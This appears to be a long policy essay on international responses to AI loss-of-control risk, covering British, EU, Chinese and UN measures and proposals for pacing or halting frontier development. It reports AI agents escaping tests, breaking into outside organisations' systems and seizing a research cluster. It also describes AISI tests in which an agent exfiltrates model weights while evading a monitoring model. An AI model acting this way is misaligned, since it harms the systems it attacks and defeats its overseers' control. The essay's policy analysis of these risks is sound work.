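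The US government's use of its legal powers is the best evidence of what it fears, since its budgets and speeches can treat AI as either a threat or a tool. It has used those powers to keep chips from Chinese companies, and it tried to punish an American company that wanted limits on military AI. None of its orders or strategies since January 2025 requires a developer to show that it can stop its own agents.

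## How other governments and the United Nations have responded

No government outside the United States can order OpenAI or Anthropic to stop an experiment in California. Leaders in Britain, the European Union and China all say that people must keep control of AI, but they have acted very differently. Britain tests the two companies' models by invitation, the European Union can fine them over their business in Europe, and China backs their competitors.

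### Britain's renamed institute

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The new name suggested that ministers now saw AI mainly as a tool that people could misuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and rules out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might also come "from the models themselves".

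The institute's work on loss of control has grown since then. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, one team designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, and another funds research on alignment. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists autonomous systems as one of six risk areas and describes 50 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, an agent has to do a legitimate job while smuggling out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without another AI model detecting it.

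AI models' success rate on self-replication tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. In December 2025 the institute thought the models would probably fail outside the laboratory, partly because they struggled to get into new computers and stay there. It also had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted.

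In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that tracking AI's ability to evade human control was one of the institute's priorities, and that it supported a £15 million alignment fund, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). A month later the fund had over £27 million for some 60 projects, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft contributed, and OpenAI gave £5.6 million. OpenAI is therefore helping to pay for the alignment research of an institute that tests its models.

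### Burnham's warning

British ministers have also treated AI as an instrument of national power. *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (Kendall, 2026) called it "the engine of economic power and of hard power" and said the country was in "a race for the future". In July the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, planned to call AI the biggest security challenge of the decade, according to *UK Gov Steps Up Action on AI Security Risks* (Turner). She was concerned about attacks on democracy, automated hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons, all of which involve people misusing AI.

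By the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was warning about AI itself. AISI had written to him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was still "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes AISI's view that there is "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI has tested leading models for years and was describing a gap in the evidence, so its warning deserves more weight than most politicians' forecasts.

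Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes the agreement he wants, a "Manchester Compact". Under it, people would be able to notice when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check their work. The fourth aim is more general: public confidence that AI is a force for good.

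Despite these plans, Britain has limited power over AI companies. It has no law specifically about AI, and AISI needs permission to test American models. In the autumn the White House barred American companies from giving British testers access to their newest models. Without access, AISI can't warn anyone about the models it most needs to examine. The White House relented after Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied for a change, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*.

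Ministers plan to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against "loss-of-control" risks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports. The bill mainly regulates likely targets of attack, such as hospitals, water companies and data centres, and would make them report serious attacks within 24 hours. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, complained that Narayan's October plans contained "no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The bill would therefore do little to stop an agent from escaping.

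Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British parliament, has proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could seriously damage British security by neutralising or getting round human authorities. This definition is unusual because it is based on the AI's effect on human control rather than on its intelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the bill would also restrict the resources needed to build such a system. The government does not support the bill and has also rejected a "kill switch" for AI models, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

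### The European Union's product law

The EU has the legal powers that Britain lacks. Its AI Act works largely like the European laws on lifts and toys. A company that sells AI for a sensitive purpose, such as sorting job applicants, must assess the risks, document how the system works and put a safety mark on it. The company must also let a person interrupt the system, for example with a stop button, so the law requires AI to be a tool when it is used for these purposes.

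The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", because rules for particular uses don't fit a model that can write poems, control a computer and search for software flaws. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Article 55 requires the makers of these models to assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, as KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) explains.

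The code of practice that accompanies these duties names loss of control as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code. The EU has therefore gone further than the United States in turning the fear of losing control into duties for companies, although the Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes.

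The incidents of 2026 are the first serious test of these duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December but may wait until January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Publicly, the Commission has said only that it sent both companies requests for information and is assessing their replies, which it received on 24 November. It wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European organisations and how the companies have changed their risk assessments since. Anthropic's case concerns the misconfigured hacking tests, in which Claude got into the systems of three organisations.

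It is uncertain whether the Act applies, because it exempts research done before a product goes on sale. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model gets out and affects the European market. On that reading, the law would protect people only after containment had failed. Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

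OpenAI could point out that the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never for sale. The Commission might have an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was for sale. Timing is also a difficulty because, although the duties have applied since August 2025, the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the attack.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which could make it worth paying for monitoring software and staff to watch dangerous tests. Fines would be a weak deterrent against an existential catastrophe because nobody could collect them afterwards, so the Commission's power to inspect models and restrict their sale matters more for that danger.

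### China's three aims

China's government wants to lead in AI, keep it under control and stop other countries from using safety as a reason to hold China back. The State Council's 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which China published in October 2023, asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also opposes forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' development of AI, and creating barriers through technological monopolies.

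Chinese officials have described loss of control more explicitly than American intelligence agencies have. In 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards warned in a safety framework that AI could acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from people. This warning is close to Carlsmith's argument. But the framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

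"Human control" can also mean political control. China's rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials in Beijing might consider a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party out of control even if its makers could switch it off at any time. Inspectors could also check whether a model deceives its operators, but a promise of human control doesn't show that they do.

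China's official suspicion of Western calls for restraint became clear after Amodei proposed in September that AI development slow down. Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. The state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

This suspicion has some basis. A freeze preserves whatever lead exists when it begins, and Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate before China joined. The United States was also tightening its limits on chips. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that Xi had complained to Biden about "small yard, high fences", an American phrase for strict controls on a few technologies. But a proposal can serve American interests and still reduce a danger to everyone.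 If China believes its own framework, it has reason to ask for terms it could accept.

### The five signs outside America

| Sign | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy documents | The prime minister promises to put AI first on the G20 agenda | The code of practice names loss of control as a systemic risk | Official texts promote AI and call for human control |
| Official in charge | The prime minister will chair a Cabinet committee | A commissioner regulates companies but runs no security service | Xi raises the subject with American presidents himself |
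| Money | AISI is getting £120 million more | The AI Office is mainly a regulator | The state backs AI heavily, but spending on control is unclear |
| Legal powers | There is no AI-specific law | The Commission can inspect, restrict and fine | Many public AI services must register |
| Intelligence | MI5 has named loss of control as a possible future threat | Member states run their own agencies | Agencies publish no comparable ranking |

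Britain shows the second and fifth signs most strongly. In October 2025 the head of MI5, its domestic security service, warned of autonomous AI systems that might "evade human oversight and control". He added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", and he did not rank the danger against terrorism or hostile states.

Britain's spending on AI safety is large for the field but small by the standards of national security. AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, while its American counterpart gets $10 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October budget added £120 million. In November, Burnham announced a single package of military aid for Ukraine, including long-range drones, worth more than twice that increase.

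The EU meets the fourth sign better than Britain does and, on loss of control, better than the United States does. It is poorly placed to meet the other signs because its member states keep responsibility for national security. China clearly treats the AI race as a national priority. The evidence on its efforts to prevent loss of control consists mostly of statements, and outsiders can do little to check what officials do in private.

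### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said so before. The agreement covers only that decision and set up no inspections.

The 2026 talks between Trump and Xi covered more subjects, but less precisely. The table separates what the governments put in writing from what American officials only said.

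| Meeting | In official statements | Said aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents, and a dialogue on AI in November | Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" |
| Shenzhen, November | China's account promised more cooperation on AI and said it should stay under human control | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said people must be involved in military decisions |

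The September agreement is the firmer of the two because both governments described it. The incident channel could help if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, since Chinese officials might otherwise assume that the United States had ordered the attack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the Chinese statement, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. None of this slows the development of AI. Trump told reporters that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", a suspicion much like China's about Amodei.

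In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep it under human control, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The military promise comes from Bessent, who described it on American television the next day. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found it in no written statement released after the talks. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

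Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The first version would require someone to take part each time a drone chose a target, while under the second a general could approve an invasion and let a swarm choose every target after that. The second would fit the Pentagon's new doctrine on targeting. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check.

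Even an unwritten promise may help a little, because an officer who objects to an autonomous weapon can now cite the president. But Bessent said the promise would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### Killer robots in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one country can block a rule. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has repeatedly called for a treaty with clear prohibitions and restrictions, and wanted countries to begin negotiating one by the end of 2026.

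Before the Geneva conference in November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed talks on a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, which depends on drones more than almost any other country, supported a new agreement or was willing to accept one, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports.

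Besides arguing its case, Russia objected to the rules of the meeting, which forced the chair to cancel several formal sessions, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The American delegation was willing to keep talking but not to accept a binding outcome. It had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Both countries build autonomous weapons and want more freedom to develop them.

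CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that delegates agreed after 4 a.m. on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible set of rules by 2028. Experts can now draft a text, which is progress after years of discussion, but nobody has promised to be bound by it. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the agreement a concrete result, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The work could take two years, and the Pentagon expects its Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating within one.

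Countries that want a treaty could leave the consensus process and write their own, an idea the Greek site InfoCom attributes to observers and former military officials. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons might shame some armies into restraint, but it would probably not bind the countries with the most drones.

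### A weapon with a commander

The laws of war place duties on people and governments. A commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians, cancel an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions. Because a rifle or a missile has no duties, lawyers look for the person who chose to use it, and the Geneva talks treat drone swarms the same way. Delegates discuss how much a commander must know about where a swarm will go, what it may hit and how to stop it. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that keep decisions to use force under human control.

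This approach suits most of the dangers swarms pose today. If a general sends 10,000 drones into a city, the useful legal question is what the general knew and ordered. Treating the swarm as a decision-maker would give the general an excuse. Rules on switching weapons off or limiting where they can go would also reduce the risk of accidental war, whatever anyone believes about superintelligence.

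Holding a commander responsible is difficult when nobody ordered the attack. Suppose an AI agent in a poorly secured test broke into a military network and took over a fleet of drones, much as OpenAI's agents took over a research cluster. Investigators could blame the officer who left the network open and the company that ran the test, but neither would have commanded the swarm. A duty to keep the drones under control would help only if their operators could still shut them off after the intrusion. The talks would not cover the agents themselves, because they are software rather than conventional weapons.

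The convention also applies to armed conflict, not to riots or ordinary policing. A government that used drones to put down a peaceful protest could violate human rights law, but a weapons treaty of this kind might not cover this use. That scope leaves out the scenario Amodei fears, in which a ruler no longer needs loyal soldiers.

UN members discuss loss of control elsewhere. In September, France convened a Security Council session at which Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that no country or company could manage the risks alone. Two days later, scientists and lawmakers at a conference beside the General Assembly called for independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to El Cronista's *UN*. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI in a speech to the Assembly. The United States can veto a binding Security Council resolution, and the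 Geneva experts have no mandate to regulate the companies that build the models.

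## Which policies depend on the answer

No international body can yet make an AI company slow down, so national governments have to choose their own policies. People who see AI as a controllable tool mostly want to protect whatever an attacker or a faulty system might damage, while people who see it as an existential threat want to slow or stop the development of more capable systems. But fearing a loss of control doesn't settle which policy to choose, because the remedies are also dangerous.

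### Resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan make the case for resilience in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering Thompson, who had written that AI might compel governments to stop companies from selling dangerous products. In their view, an intervention is more extraordinary the more of these marks it has:

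- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that officials expect rather than harm that has occurred.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

Each of these features means a measure needs stronger justification, though none rules it out. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release fairly ordinary and chip export controls modest. They object much more to licences for new models and restrictions on open ones.

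They cite encryption as a warning from history. The US government feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages, so it restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and later executive decisions undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. The example shows how a government can nearly cripple a defensive technology by treating it as a weapon. It is a better guide to misuse than to loss of control, since encryption software doesn't pursue goals.

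Companies and governments responded to internet worms by paying people to report flaws, building safer browsers and repairing software faster, rather than by restricting access to computers. They also used programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found far more flaws than any person could, and anyone can download them, including criminals. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They now want AI-assisted searches for flaws to reach schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies.

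They would treat biological weapons similarly. Someone with instructions from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments could track dangerous materials and require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders. Trusted experts could try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these defences. These measures would also work against a terrorist who had never used AI.

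### A lead of a few months

Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single barrier. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The main methods for building AI, by contrast, are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat all these controls and leave a country that had relied on them with no other defences ready.

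Giving defenders access to a model a few months early can be valuable if they use the time. A software company that learns of a flaw in March can repair it before June, when criminals get a model that finds the same flaw. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this argument for early access, but many hospitals and power companies will not install the repair by June.

Resilience has its own weakness because it requires many people to act. Congress must provide money, agencies must cooperate, and thousands of local bodies must improve their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at this, and that an order aimed at a few AI companies is much easier to issue.

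Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is mainly about misuse, and their second mark of an extraordinary policy fits loss of control poorly. If a thief uses a model to rob a bank, restricting the developer burdens someone other than the thief. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was running them. A law on dangerous internal tests would therefore restrict the responsible party, and if Congress passed it in the usual way, it wouldn't bypass normal government. The law would still be precautionary where no harm had occurred, but by their test it would be much less extraordinary than a ban on open models.

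### Pacing

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should regulate frontier models much as they regulate aircraft. He proposed compulsory outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. The government could block a model that failed. He thought stricter rules should wait until AI looked more like nuclear material than an aeroplane.

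In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. One signatory warned that a badly handled slowdown could make things worse.

By September Amodei did want a slowdown, and proposed three steps that need not happen strictly in order:

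1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some such agreements would need government help, presumably because competition law makes it risky for rivals to hold back products together.
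3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify them.

Evaluators come first because nobody can rely on a promise to slow down without a way to check it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wanted companies to set voluntary standards while legislators worked on laws, which take time.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns the plan into five principles for legislation. The table follows Mathur's descriptions in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* and the passages that the AI Futures Project quotes.

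| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed organisations test models, and the government can block training, internal use or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company admits them |
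| A speed limit | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones |
| Pacing the frontier | Companies may not train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability until safety and security improve to match |

Unlike Trump's June order, these rules would apply well before release, so they would have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

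Governments could instead limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei is open to this but prefers blocking unsafe models, because that gives companies a reason to develop safer ones. The AI Futures Project prefers the limit. In the project's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the science of risk assessment is so weak that judgements about which models are safe would be disputed. Inspectors could measure computing power more easily than safety, but a limit would slow careful companies as much as careless ones.

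### What voluntary delays achieve

Anthropic has moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei said the company wanted to meet a higher standard. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 extra employees to safety and security work and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve AI capabilities.

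The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic can continue its other research and find better methods while the training run is on hold. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
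|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are also medians, and they assume that the wait lasts throughout the acceleration in AI research that the group expects. Nobody has observed such an acceleration from start to finish, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The comparison between a single delay and a repeated one is more reliable. The estimate also measures only lost time, and six weeks of security repairs could prevent a theft or an escape even if they postponed nothing.

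Competition makes longer delays hard to sustain. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) points out that a company that waits can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. This year OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, but according to Rodriguez it then released its Astra model even though outside testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe.

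People who fear extinction disagree about whether a careful company should pause alone. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the careful companies to stay ahead and then use their whole lead for alignment research just before anyone builds superintelligence, which a company that had already paused would have no lead to do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could pause, move its researchers to alignment and products, and start again if nobody followed. It would lose some of its lead but would also test whether its rivals meant what they said about slowing down.

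### An international halt

Yudkowsky called for a global shutdown in 2023. His co-author, Soares, repeated their book's warning in September 2026 in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. If that warning is right, a 90-day wait is far too short.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) draft a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's reporting rule. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10^24, would have exceeded the limit. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People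 could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because without limits on research, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. After five years at that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 calculations would take about 4 × 10^21, which is below even the monitoring threshold.

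Researchers at MIRI support better defences but think they are not enough. Some attacks may always be cheaper than the defence against them, and attackers may strike before defenders are ready. A superintelligence might also invent weapons nobody has prepared for. Resilience can still help before a superintelligence exists, but it would not stop a system that could defeat every defence. People who hold the normal technology view doubt that anyone will build such a system.

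Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI says that a treaty would need the Senate's approval and that the technology to verify China's compliance does not exist yet. MIRI's draft treaty relies at first on inspectors with physical access to the chips, which avoids part of the technical problem but requires a lot of trust. Harris expects Trump and Xi to negotiate only after an AI disaster that kills many people.

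The AI Futures Project's position is between Amodei's and MIRI's. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens an earlier version of the plan to a fairy tale because it needs leaders to put aside politics and self-interest.

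### When a measure is worth its cost

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a safety measure that costs 1 unit would cut its chance by a tenth. If the chance is 5%, the measure lowers it to 4.5%. That saves 5 units on average (0.5% of 1,000), so the measure is worth having. It breaks even when the chance is 1%, because it then saves 1 unit on average (0.1% of 1,000).

If the measure also adds a 0.5% chance of another harm of 200 units, its expected downside rises by 1 unit to 2. The measure is then worth adopting only if the chance of the catastrophe is above 2%.

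| Chance of catastrophe | Average gain without the side effect | Average gain with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1.5% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5% | 4 | 3 |

People who agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1.5% could therefore disagree about the measure solely because of its side effect. The person more worried about catastrophe may even be the one who objects. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the chance of the side effect at 3% would expect an average cost of 7 units and an average saving of 5, and would reject the measure. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1.5% and expects no side effect would accept it.

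Scher and colleagues report that Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%, far above most forecasters' estimates. He still calls a pause in AI development undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first and partly because people would lose the benefits of AI. His own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. MIRI's researchers accept that a halt has drawbacks but think racing is more dangerous. Neither side would change its policy just because a better survey moved the probability by a few points.

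The threshold also depends on how much the measure reduces the risk. If the measure in the example cut the chance of catastrophe by only a hundredth, the threshold would rise from 1% to 10%, or to 20% with the side effect. The complaint that nonproliferation is brittle and the estimate of 2 to 3 days both concern the size of this reduction.

Someone who counts future generations, as Bostrom does, might put the loss at a million units rather than a thousand. The threshold without side effects then falls to 0.001%, so almost any precaution seems justified unless it also puts the whole future at risk. A worldwide system for tracking chips and researchers could do that by helping a tyrant take permanent control, and the loss might be just as large. If the system cut a 5% chance of extinction by a tenth, it would remove half a percentage point of risk, so it would be worthwhile only if it added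 less than half a point of risk from tyranny.

Better cyber defence has mostly good side effects. If it cost 1 unit and saved 2 by stopping ordinary criminals, it would be worth the cost even if the chance of an AI catastrophe were zero.

### Who pays the evaluators

Some critics of pacing object to who is proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that the AI industry should not design its own regulation. The danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

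Karpf's best evidence concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires banks to accept those supervisors and enforces this with heavy fines. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned that much from the company's own backers would hardly be independent, and Karpf expects evaluators who earned a fifth of it to apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

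Karpf wrote in September, when Anthropic's commitment was voluntary. Amodei's November principles address part of the objection, because a law would require evaluators at every frontier company. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that states should stay free to pass stricter rules in most areas and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to weaken its regulators would be unlikely to make these requests. But a law that requires evaluators doesn't determine who pays them, and large companies can afford audits that might ruin a small competitor.

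The evidence so far is mixed. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's August risk report, so access has not silenced it. But Anthropic cut much of METR's most useful evidence, and Mowshowitz thinks companies are giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised. He also worries that a company could technically comply with a rule on risk assessments while hiding what matters. A regulator that collected fees from the companies and chose the evaluators itself would answer much of Karpf's objection.

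### Measures that both views support

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, choose preparations for a possible slowdown by looking for "low-regret" policies, which would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. People can support such policies for different reasons.

| Measure | If AI is a controllable tool | If AI could escape control |
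|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Other companies learn which precautions failed | Governments see warning signs before agents become more capable |
| Outside audits | Customers and regulators can check a company's claims | Evaluators can look for misalignment before release |
| Liability | Careless companies pay for the damage they cause | Companies have a reason to contain their agents |
| Better cyber defence | Criminals and hostile states do less harm | Escaped agents find fewer computers to seize |
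| Screening of DNA orders | Terrorists find it harder to make a pathogen | So does an AI system working through hired people |

Liability, like the EU's fines, would only weakly deter conduct that risks extinction. Kapoor and Narayanan write that both sides accept measures such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Despite this agreement, they had seen no concrete federal action on these measures when they wrote their essay.

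Other policies depend much more on who is right. A ban on general AI research makes sense only if superintelligence is possible and likely to escape control. Waiting periods and limits on computing power are easier to justify because they could also give defenders time to repair software. Still, a 90-day wait is hard to defend to someone who expects control to keep pace with AI's capabilities without it. Releasing the most capable models openly, as Delangue favours, makes sense only if people can keep control of them.

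Amodei's fifth principle could appeal to some people on both sides because it would block nothing until a model crossed a set threshold without adequate safeguards. If Kapoor and Narayanan's cautious optimism about control is justified, companies would usually have those safeguards and the rule would seldom stop them. Kapoor and Narayanan might still object to giving officials the power at all, because they expect other powerful technologies to follow AI and fear that governments would demand similar controls over each one.
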